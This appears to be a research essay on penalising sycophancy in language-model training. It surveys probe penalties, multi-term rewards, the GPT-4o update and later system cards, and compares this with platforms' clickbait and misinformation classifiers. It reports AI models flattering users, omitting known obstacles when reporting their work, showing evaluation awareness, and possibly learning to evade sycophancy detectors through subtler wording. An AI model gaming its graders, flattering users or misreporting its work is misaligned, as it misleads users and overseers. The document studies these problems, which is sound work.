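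Separate benchmarks did little to reveal the harmful behaviour. Models trained on user feedback scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the small difference disappeared when 2 percent of users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing general safety examples into the training, which improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Even a benchmark that is independent of the training signal can fail to detect harmful behaviour if its prompts do not resemble the ones that trigger it.

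The study had no real users, and some of its settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. It can show that user ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is in deployed assistants.

### A sycophancy probe used as a penalty

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a nearly unchanged version of the formula that subtracts λ times a penalty score from the reward. The penalty score came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They attached the probe to the reward model itself because they reasoned that a reward model may represent sycophancy internally even when it fails to give sycophantic responses lower scores.

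Papadatos and Freedman assembled just under 400 examples to train the probe. Some were opinion questions in which agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on those learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added questions with correct answers, and on these they labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The probe, attached to a reward model based on a 13-billion-parameter Llama, reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out examples. They weighted it so that, on a typical poem, its score varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

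A language model gave feedback on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user claimed to like the poem, and once after the user claimed to dislike it. For each claim, Papadatos and Freedman calculated the percentage of poems that received more positive feedback than they had with no opinion given. The positivity gap is the difference between these two percentages, and it would be near zero for a model that ignored the user's taste.

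They then used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32. As N increased, the gap widened under the original reward but narrowed when the reward included the probe's penalty. A second reward model did not favour sycophancy and reduced the gap even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

GPT-4 compared the tone of the responses without using the probe's scores, so the outcome measure was separate from the training signal. The measure was noisy, however. In a check on 20 poems, GPT-4's verdict changed 17.5 percent of the time when the two responses swapped places, and Papadatos and Freedman averaged both orders to reduce this effect. More basically, the measure covers only tone. One of the probe's training sets used neutral feedback on poems as its examples of non-sycophantic answers, so a penalty could close the gap in tone by making all feedback neutral, without making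 any of it more accurate.

There was also little opportunity for evasion in this experiment, because Papadatos and Freedman did not train the language model. Choosing the best of 32 answers can favour one that the probe misjudges, but the model stays the same for the next batch. Under GRPO, the misjudged answer would become more common and further training could build on it. The result therefore shows that a probe can improve the choice among ordinary answers, but not whether the improvement would last through a long training run.

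### Splitting the reward into five terms

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained policies with GRPO. They argue that a single reward doesn't distinguish between giving in to user pressure and ignoring the evidence in the prompt. An assistant that repeats one view regardless of evidence would look firm under pressure, so rewarding firmness alone could train an assistant to ignore evidence.

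They built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and general opinions. Each group has one question and two sets of evidence that point in opposite directions. In the pressured versions, the user asserts a view as an interested student, an experienced professional or a Nobel laureate. For each set of evidence, the model first answers without pressure, and this answer becomes the baseline. A separate language model then estimates whether a new answer follows from the baseline or contradicts it. The reward combines five terms:

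- Pressure resistance rewards an answer that does not contradict the baseline.
- Context fidelity rewards an answer that follows from the baseline for the evidence given.
- Position consistency applies when the evidence goes against the user, and rewards an answer that takes the side the evidence supports.
- Agreement suppression lowers the reward for stock hedging phrases and for endorsing the user's stated opinion.
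- Factual correctness gives extra weight to matching the baseline in mathematics and physics, where Mohsin and colleagues treat it as the correct answer.

Most of these terms depend on how an answer relates to the evidence or to the model's own unpressured answer, so rewording a capitulation should not hide it, as long as the comparison model interprets both answers correctly. The hedging term is weaker because it depends on recognising particular phrases, as Facebook's 2016 clickbait system did. The unpressured answer would also set the wrong standard if it were itself sycophantic.

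An early version of the training, which set no minimum length, went wrong in a different way. The policy drifted towards short, hedging answers, which averaged fewer than 60 tokens (word fragments) by step 400. The answers in a group then earned nearly equal rewards, so GRPO had little to learn from. Mohsin and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward to answers of fewer than 60 words. They also raised the KL weight to 0.2 after lower values led to collapse.

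Mohsin and colleagues' four main measures improved for most of the seven models they trained, but this is weak evidence because the measures use the same comparison model as the reward. The agreement measure also uses the same kind of hedging detector as the agreement penalty, so a policy that had switched to hedges the detector does not recognise would score well on both. Removing one reward term mainly worsened the corresponding measure, and Mohsin and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy was not exploiting the comparison model. But each measure closely matches its reward term, so the same pattern could appear even if the policy was exploiting it. One Llama model's results after training on factual and opinion prompts are identical on all four measures, which suggests reporting errors.

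The better evidence comes from SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark with forms of pressure that did not appear in training. When users suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by about 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested. Because this measure is separate from the training reward, the drop suggests that the policies learned more than how to satisfy the comparison model on familiar prompts. The sycophancy rate on these questions was still between 53 and 64 percent after training. The models rarely gave in to "Are you sure?" even before training, and that rate fell by up to 4 points. Their tendency to be kinder about the user's own work fell by 2 to 7 points.

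Mohsin and colleagues also tested prompts in which the pressure was part of a story, such as a professor's opinion or the years the user had spent on an argument. The trained model generally held its position better than the original did, except on opinion questions where the user was emotionally invested.

They also report in their conclusion that two kinds of sycophancy on another benchmark, ELEPHANT, fell by 11 to 18 points, while framing and moral sycophancy did not improve. They explain that improving on those two requires the assistant to challenge the user's premise, which the training never rewarded. The same problem arises in the houseplant plan when the user asks how to find subscribers for a box that loses $4 each time it ships. The user hasn't stated an opinion for the assistant to resist, so an answer about advertising could get a perfect score for consistency without mentioning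 the loss.

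## Sycophancy penalties in deployed assistants: what fell and what remained

Evidence about deployed assistants is more limited than the experimental evidence and comes mainly from developers' own reports and benchmarks that outsiders run on finished models. The best-known sycophancy failure, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, probably did not involve evasion.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

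OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use had shown that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had passed OpenAI's review. Offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small number of users who were given the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were working on related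 problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy.

The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests measured what users liked, as did the thumbs-up signal added in training, so they were unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoy. Choosing between models by such tests also optimises for approval a second time.

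Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to evade a sycophancy classifier. If, as the company believes, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, flattery presumably increased because training discouraged it less. The flattery was also easy to notice, and a model that had learned to evade a good detector would probably have been subtler.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test models before release.

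### A sycophancy score in GPT-5's training

Three months later, OpenAI reported that it had trained its next models against sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, explains that changing a system prompt affects responses less than changing the training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal. This is in effect a sycophancy penalty, though OpenAI does not give its weight or explain how it produced the scores.

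OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (64 percent lower), and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040 (72 percent lower). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less prevalent in a random sample of the fast model's responses than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75 percent less prevalent for paid users. OpenAI called the A/B results preliminary.

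The random sample makes the online result more informative than a test on selected prompts. But OpenAI reported only relative changes. A 69 percent drop for free users would leave 3.1 percent of responses sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate was 10 percent, but 0.31 percent if it was 1 percent. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides the penalty, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop the penalty caused.

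OpenAI does not say in its section on sycophancy whether the scorer used in training also produced the offline scores or the prevalence figures. If it did, any sycophancy the scorer missed would have escaped the penalty and been left out of those results. Cundy and Gleave avoided this problem by having a separate model judge whether their trained policies lied.

The resulting error could be large. In the invented houseplant example, the penalty model's flags fell by 66 percent in the run that reduced sycophancy and by 70 percent in the run that more than doubled it. A 69 percent drop would be compatible with either outcome if it was measured with the training scorer and that scorer had similar gaps. GPT-5's sycophancy may well have fallen by as much as OpenAI reported, but independent labels are needed to rule out an increase.

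The same card describes such a check for a different fault, factual errors. OpenAI had a model grade the errors and people independently assess the same claims, and the two agreed 75 percent of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, it concluded that its grader tended to find more errors than people did. The section on sycophancy has no comparable figure. A risk that OpenAI acknowledges in its section on deception also applies to a sycophancy scorer: models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

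### What later system cards add

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The name suggests replies that are too discouraging. An assistant that found fault with every business plan would get an excellent sycophancy score but be useless to someone whose plan was sound. Developers therefore need to measure deserved praise as well as undeserved praise, or a strong penalty could replace undeserved praise with undeserved criticism.

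OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports on several kinds of deception, which overlaps with sycophancy but differs from it, since an assistant can deceive people without pleasing them and can please them by selecting true statements. On prompts representative of ChatGPT use, GPT-5.5 showed some kinds of deception more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and others less often. The measured rate of fabricated facts rose, although OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives.

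OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 models showed something closer to selective emphasis. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent that reports a finished task but leaves out a failed test resembles an assistant that praises the houseplant business but leaves out the $34. The causes may differ, because training may have rewarded the agent for appearing to finish the job rather than for pleasing the user. OpenAI's evaluation caught these omissions, so they are not evidence that the models evaded it.

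The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, known as evaluation awareness. If such a model behaves better during tests, its offline sycophancy score will be too low. Measurements on real traffic avoid most of this problem if the scorer can recognise sycophancy.

### Benchmarks of subtler forms

If GPT-5's scorer mostly detected open flattery, subtler forms of sycophancy could have survived or spread. Researchers have benchmarks for three of them: giving in to the user over several turns, following the user's framing, and protecting the user's self-image.

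*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 500 conversations of five turns each. In 100 debates, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user repeatedly disagreed without offering an argument. In 200 conversations, the user's question assumed a stereotype, and in another 200 it assumed a false belief. The user then pressed the point, for example with anecdotes. The main score is roughly the average number of turns before the model departs from the expected position, up to five.

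GPT-4o scored 4.67 in the debates, 2.92 on false beliefs and only 1.23 on stereotypes. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, showed the same pattern, scoring 4.90, 2.35 and 1.32. Both models kept their positions when the user openly disagreed but soon accepted an unstated assumption, so a developer who tested only open disagreement would have missed most of the problem. GPT-4o was also the judge. All these models predate GPT-5, so the scores don't measure the effect of its sycophancy training.

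Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how far framing moves a model's verdict when the facts stay the same. They asked each question with a nudge towards an answer and again with a nudge away from it, then calculated

S = log₁₀(share choosing the answer when nudged towards it ÷ share choosing it when nudged away)

A score of 0 means the nudge had no effect, and a score of 1 means the answer was ten times as common when the user favoured it. For posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly in a personal conflict, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (3.3 times as common) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (1.35 times). When the models had to choose the better of two answers to a question, Mistral's average rose to 1.35, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest, at 0.25. Nudges generally had more effect when the user sounded more certain.

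The largest scores can be misleading because Bhalla and Gligorić add a millionth to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. If a model chooses the answer even once in 500 prompts when nudged away from it, the score can't exceed 2.7. Mistral's highest score is 5.97, so it must never have chosen the answer in that case, and the exact score depends mainly on the added constant. A few such cases can also inflate an average.

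On contested yes-or-no questions, telling a model "Do not be sycophantic" partly reduced sycophancy in Claude Sonnet and Opus but increased it in Llama 4 Scout. Worked examples that made the model consider the opposite nudge before answering did much better, cutting Llama's score from 0.97 to 0.07 when the user sounded moderately certain. However, they also made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict the user, do so more. The models had to answer with a single word or letter in the main tests, so these scores measure changes of verdict but not selective emphasis in a longer reply.

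The ELEPHANT benchmark measures social sycophancy, the excessive protection of the user's self-image, in longer replies. GPT-4o judges whether a piece of advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a premise it should have challenged. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran it on three small open models and averaged four of its measures. The finished models scored between 74 and 87 percent. Comforting someone is often appropriate, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the advice was bad, and the benchmark includes advice written by people as a comparison.

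These tests measure different things. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways earlier studies had measured sycophancy, from inventing a persona for the user to asking "Are you sure?" They found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. A drop on one test and a rise on another could therefore reflect different definitions of sycophancy rather than a shift from one form to another.

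More importantly, each of these scores describes a model at one moment, so it doesn't measure what training changed. If a penalised assistant still gives in after three turns, it may have learned to do so in place of open flattery, or it may have done so before the penalty too.

### Sycophancy from before preference training

The rival explanation is that a penalty removes open flattery but never affected the sycophancy that remains. Researchers can assess this by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Developers first pre-train a base model, then use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then use preference training to teach the model to favour responses that people or other models preferred. Some add further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

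Yang and colleagues tested checkpoints of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 in three ways. They challenged correct answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals, asked for the models' opinions after the user had stated one, and ran ELEPHANT. The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
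| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
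| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the score after fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But on ELEPHANT, the earlier stages added 27 to 35 points to the base model's score. The base models already scored high on one ELEPHANT measure, accepting the user's premise. This was also one of the faults that Mohsin and colleagues' five-part reward failed to reduce.

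The 92 percent figure slightly understates the importance of preference training. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time, so 50 percent is the neutral point. Tülu 3 was 42 points above it after preference training, and 34.8 of those points, or 83 percent, were already present after fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest increase on that test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

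Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly as preference data did, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. However, other assistants that had already had preference training wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. Human approval may therefore have shaped these models indirectly, through the answers they learned to imitate.

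*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these results, because it found that base models rarely capitulate. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In another, the user objected after the model answered.

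Base models already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. But when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, abandoning at most 20 percent at nearly every level of certainty. The finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they had given with low certainty and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had given with the highest certainty. If the user named a different answer in the second turn, the finished models switched to it in 61 to 100 percent of cases.

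The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Yao and colleagues attribute capitulation to post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation was highest after fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, which matches the rebuttal scores in the table. Base models probably had high rebuttal scores because Yang and colleagues' rebuttals included justifications and citations, whereas a bare objection gives the model no reason to change its answer. Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3, rarely gave in to a bare objection but switched about half the time when the user named an alternative.

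Yao and colleagues also show why a lower rate of changed answers can be misleading. They define a model's lead as the logarithm of the ratio of its own answer's probability to the suggested answer's probability. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60 percent and the user's answer 30 percent. Its lead is log(60/30), or 0.69, so it changes its answer if the user's opinion shifts the log-odds by 1 toward the user's answer. If more training moves the probabilities to 95 and 2 percent, the lead grows to 3.86 and the same shift no longer changes the answer. Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20. Finished models therefore changed fewer answers than their base models in single-turn tests, even though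 the user's opinion influenced them just as much.

The largest of these studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), separates how much a model yields from which questions it yields on. It covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. Huang and Cai supplied the model's initial verdict on a short moral story and then had the user disagree. They subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed after a neutral remark, to account for changes that happen without pressure.

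In most families, the models already yielded before post-training. In OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter version, disagreement raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pre-training, and by 59 points within 2,000 steps after the developers added data containing instructions. Apertus, another open model, yielded little until supervised fine-tuning. Differences in how much instruction data base models have seen may explain part of the disagreement among researchers about them. Yielding typically rose or fell by about 11 points between the base model and the finished model.

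The questions on which a model yielded changed much more. Once Huang and Cai accounted for how each model answered without pressure, the base model's pattern predicted very little of the finished model's. Two models trained from the same Llama base could also differ greatly. For example, in one story the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, one model's probability of changing it rose from 12 to 94 percent, and the other's rose from 49 to 60 percent.

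These studies make it plausible that subtle sycophancy would persist under a penalty. An assistant may learn to validate users and abandon correct answers by imitating examples before any penalty applies, and a penalty triggered only by open praise would do little to discourage this behaviour. Other work suggests that training could remove one form of sycophancy and leave another in place. According to Clubic's *« Tu as raison »*, a study presented in October 2026 found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the others.

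But evasion is still possible even if the reference model already had the habit, because training can select and strengthen that habit. None of the three checkpoint studies compared training with and without a sycophancy penalty, and the models they tested were mostly much smaller than commercial assistants.

### Separating evasion from a remainder

The direct test is to train two copies of the same checkpoint identically, except that only one gets the penalty. People who do not see the penalty scores then label responses from the starting checkpoint and both copies, counting open and subtle sycophancy separately.

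The next table covers the houseplant question. The first two rows use the earlier invented values, with β at 1. The other rows show two hypothetical outcomes for the copy trained with the penalty.

| | Open flattery | Subtle sycophancy | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Trained without the penalty | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Trained with it: remainder | 2% | 11% | 87% |
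| Trained with it: evasion | 2% | 35% | 63% |

If the remaining subtle sycophancy is just what the penalty failed to remove, it is about as common as in the copy trained without the penalty, and candid answers replace the open flattery. If the assistant has learned to evade the penalty, subtle sycophancy is more common than in that copy. The penalty model's flags would barely distinguish the two cases. At the flag rates used earlier, the share of responses flagged would fall from 29 percent to about 5 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

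Evaluators should report open and subtle sycophancy each as a share of all responses. As a share of sycophantic responses, the subtle kind would rise from 25 to 85 percent even if it were no more frequent than before, because the open kind had fallen. Someone who looked only at the remaining sycophantic responses would wrongly conclude that sycophancy had moved into subtler forms.

The unpenalised copy is necessary because ordinary training also changes subtle behaviour. Training for approval alone can make selective emphasis more common, and Huang and Cai's results show that the questions on which a model yields can change greatly during ordinary post-training. A new pattern of capitulation after training with a penalty is therefore not evidence that the penalty caused it. Several pairs of copies would be better than one, since separate training runs can differ by chance. Checkpoints from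 partway through training would also help, because if the policy is learning to evade the penalty, subtle sycophancy should keep rising in the penalised copies after open flattery has nearly disappeared.

To count omissions, the labellers need prompts for which they know what a candid answer must contain. The houseplant plan works because any useful assessment must mention that each box costs more than it earns. The same plan can appear once as the user's own dream and once as a stranger's proposal. If the assistant misses the loss in both versions, the likely cause is poor reasoning. If it mentions the loss only for the stranger's plan, it is probably sparing the user's feelings. For capitulation, the labellers can compare how the assistant responds to an objection and to a neutral remark, on questions where both copies had a similar lead before the user replied.

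Results on constructed prompts may not carry over to ordinary use, so the developer should also label responses to a random sample of real prompts. OpenAI already does most of this. For GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations with personal details removed, had the new model rewrite the final response, and labelled the results automatically. It also did this with the previous model and, by comparing the results with that model's original responses, found that the procedure itself introduced errors. With human labels instead of automatic ones, the method could be used to compare penalised and unpenalised copies of a model.

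Smaller shifts take more labelling to detect. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent chance of detection, people would need to label about 45 responses from each copy to detect a rise in subtle sycophancy from 11 to 35 percent. Detecting a rise from 11 to 13 percent would take more than 4,000 from each.

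## Platform methods that lose force against a trained model

Labelling can reveal that a penalised assistant has learned to evade its penalty, but developers would rather prevent the evasion. Platforms have tried to stop publishers from evading classifiers by keeping the classifiers secret, punishing repeat offenders, making evasion expensive, and giving publishers notice and time to change. Each method relies on a limit on what a publisher can see, afford or risk, and a policy in training mostly lacks these limits.

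| | Publisher | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Traffic, which also depends on the news, the season and rivals | A reward for every sampled response, with the penalty already subtracted |
| Speed | Days or weeks between changes | A change after every batch of responses |
| Cost of evasion | Staff time, skill and lost clicks | The KL penalty, the search for a response that passes, and lost approval |
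| Reputation | Past offences can reduce the reach of later posts | None within a training run |

### Keeping the classifier secret

A publisher that does not know what a classifier looks for has to infer it from traffic, which is noisy. Suppose the reach of a page's posts typically varies by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction for reasons unrelated to wording. The publisher would need about 33 posts with a phrase and 33 without it to be reasonably sure of noticing that the phrase halves reach. By then the platform may have retrained the classifier.

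The field experiment in Kenya showed that this kind of ignorance can protect an ordinary classifier. Secrecy can backfire, however, when the classifier already allows for gaming. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied people who have to guess a classifier from a sample of its decisions. They defined

price of opacity = error rate when people guess the classifier − error rate when they know it

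A positive price means that the classifier's owner would make fewer mistakes by publishing the classifier. In the earlier example of informativeness scores, the platform sets the threshold at 8 to pass only headlines that start above 6. A publisher that starts at 7 and knows the threshold will raise its headline to 8. If it doesn't know the threshold and guesses 7.9, it will stop there, and the platform will demote a sound headline. If every publisher makes the same small error, the platform will demote all the sound headlines that started between 6 and 8.

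Ghalme and colleagues simulated the problem with 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, using Hardt and colleagues' method to build the classifier. Hiding the classifier raised its error rate (the "price of opacity") by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, the classifier rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under full information, because they had guessed its rule wrongly. Applicants with few contacts on the site had less to learn from, as a small independent publisher might. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work on how unequal access to such examples makes outcomes unfair between groups.

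These results do not show that platforms should publish their classifiers. Ghalme and colleagues compared secret and open versions of a classifier designed on the assumption that people know how it works. An ordinary classifier may lose far more accuracy from disclosure. They also constructed a case in which secrecy reduced errors.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied an owner who keeps changing the classifier. In their model, people know only past versions and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each version counts γ times as much as the next newer one. Keeping the current version secret can then multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. This is probably because the newest version people know carries only about a tenth of the weight, so they keep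 responding to old rules long after the owner has corrected them. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same disguise. Both results assume the hardest possible sequence of people, so secrecy might add far fewer mistakes on a typical platform.

In AI training, the classifier's misses show up in the reward. Suppose a developer samples eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts before every update. Each update then uses 8,000 scores, while a page that posts 15 items a day gets fewer than 5,500 traffic results in a year. The scores are also easier to compare than traffic results, because each set of eight responses answers the same prompt and the same penalty model judges them all.

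Withholding the detector's scores from the training algorithm does not prevent evasion. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the detector only helped to label the data, but the model could still learn from the reward model which lies tended to go unpunished. The detector relied partly on the syntax of an answer, so unusual wording could fool it.

Still, a developer can slow the process by giving the policy less information, as off-policy training does. A pass-or-fail penalty also reveals less than a continuous score, which rewards a flattering answer for being slightly less detectable even before it passes. The developer can keep a classifier fully secret only by leaving it out of training, and then it can measure evasion but does not discourage it.

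Training also removes the main disadvantage of secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues explain that a firm that hides its classifier no longer knows how people will respond to it. A developer can see how a model responds by sampling the policy after any update and reading what it writes.

### Penalties on the source

Platforms can also reduce the reach of everything a source posts. Peysakhovich and Hendrix's clickbait measure did this to Pages and domains, and restored their reach once they stopped posting clickbait. Facebook applies a similar rule to sources that repeatedly share claims its fact-checking partners have rated false, and it extended the rule to personal accounts in 2021 (Facebook, *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*). Repeat offenders face 90-day penalties, including lower placement of all their posts (Meta, *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*).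 Meta has a separate approach in the United States (Meta, *Fact-Checked Misinformation*).

Suppose a page publishes 90 candid headlines that get 7 units of traffic each and 10 clickbait ones that get 10 each, for a total of 730. With only candid headlines, it would get 700. If the platform halves the reach of only the clickbait posts it catches, clickbait lowers the page's expected traffic only when the classifier catches more than 60 percent of it. If the platform halves the reach of the whole page, the page risks 365 units to gain 30, so clickbait lowers its expected traffic once the chance of a page-wide demotion exceeds about 8 percent. A page-wide demotion also reduces the reach of clickbait that the classifier missed.

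The best measurements of such a rule come from Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*. They studied misinformation, where fact-checkers, rather than a clickbait classifier, make the initial judgement. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days made an account a repeat offender. Vincent and colleagues used this rule to infer when Facebook was probably demoting a source, and compared the source's engagement (likes and other reactions, comments and shares) during those periods with its engagement at other times. For one set of groups, they instead used the groups' public posts saying they had received a demotion notice, and compared engagement in the 30 days before the notice with the 30 days after.

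| Sources | Number | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that had posted about a demotion notice | 81 | −16% |
| Groups that repeatedly shared false links | 138 | −31% |
| Websites with widely shared false articles | 275 | −41% |
| Other websites, mostly with smaller audiences | 168 | −47% |

Earlier work by two of the same researchers found that pages temporarily lost about 50 percent. Enforcement was uneven. *Investigating Facebook's policies to tackle misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Thero and Vincent, 2020) found that only some of the accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation had periods of reduced popularity.

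Vincent and colleagues had no data on views and could only estimate when each demotion began and ended. They think this made the measured drops smaller than the true ones. Other differences between the periods could have affected the results in either direction. For example, a source may cover different topics while it is sharing false stories. The study discloses that Vincent also heads Science Feedback, which supplied some of the fact-checks and has Facebook as a customer.

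The groups did not visibly reform. Among the 81 that had posted about a notice, the median number of posts per day fell from 14.4 to 11.9, but the change was not significant at the 5 percent level. The median share of links to websites with low credibility ratings was 10 percent before and after. Total daily engagement with the repeat-offender groups showed no trend during 2021. Total engagement with the websites eventually declined, but it followed the same pattern on Twitter, so Facebook's rule was probably not the cause.

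These measures are too crude to detect rewording. A group that replaced an explicit false claim with a hint could have posted just as often and linked to the same websites. According to Rappler, a Philippine news site, Vincent told a fact-checkers' conference in Oslo that many groups had learned to avoid saying outright that vaccines kill children, and instead reported that somebody had died after being vaccinated. He gave no count of such posts. The new wording relies on selective emphasis, as does an assistant that leaves out the $34.

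Sources could also remove the penalty without changing what they posted next. A group's administrators could cancel a strike by deleting the post, even after most of its readers had seen it, and a page or website could cancel one by adding a correction. Vincent and colleagues recommend counting a cancelled strike as half a strike and looking at more than 90 days of a source's history.

A determined source can also spread its material through others. *Monitoring misinformation related interventions by Facebook, Twitter and YouTube*, a working paper by Shabayek, Théro and colleagues (2022), describes Twitter's 308-day suspension of the account of the website LifeSiteNews. Tweets linking to the site averaged 960 a day during the suspension, compared with 977 a day in the same period a year earlier. Other users clearly kept sharing the site's articles, though the number of tweets might have grown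 without the suspension. Innes and Innes (2021), in *De-platforming disinformation*, use the term "minion accounts" for secondary accounts that people set up to continue the work of someone Facebook has removed. Suspension and removal are both stronger measures than demotion.

Source penalties have much less effect in training. When a feed demotes one page, other pages take its place. In a training run, one policy writes all the responses, so there is no better source to promote. Suppose a developer decided that the policy had produced too many violations and subtracted 1 from the reward of every response. In the first houseplant example, the rewards would fall from −0.70, 1.30 and 0.94 to −1.70, 0.30 and −0.06. The group's average would also fall by 1 and its standard deviation would stay the same, so every advantage would be unchanged and GRPO would make the same update. The uniform penalty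 would not change the KL-regularised optimum either, because it lowers the weight of every response by the same factor.

A publisher may give up a profitable headline today because a bad record could reduce its reach next month. A standard training update, however, uses only the rewards for the current batch, so a policy's earlier offences do not reduce its reward for an undetected omission in that batch.

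The nearest counterpart to punishing a source is to reject a whole checkpoint, as OpenAI in effect did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. This spares users all of the checkpoint's responses, including those a penalty model would have missed, but it does not deter later checkpoints. If the developer restarts from an earlier checkpoint with the same rewards, training will tend to produce the same behaviour again, so the developer has to change the rewards, the data or the training method.

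Rejection does have an advantage over penalizing each response, because it reveals very little about the test. Choosing one of eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits of information. Training is therefore less likely to find the test's blind spots than those of a penalty model that scores every response, but a developer who keeps adjusting the training until a checkpoint passes will gradually lose this advantage.

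A developer could also treat a conversation as the source, so that open flattery in one turn lowers the reward for every turn. Conversations sampled from the same prompt do compete with one another, so this penalty would change the advantages. It could discourage subtle sycophancy that tends to occur alongside open flattery, but not sycophancy in a conversation where every turn passes the classifier.

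### Raising the cost of evasion
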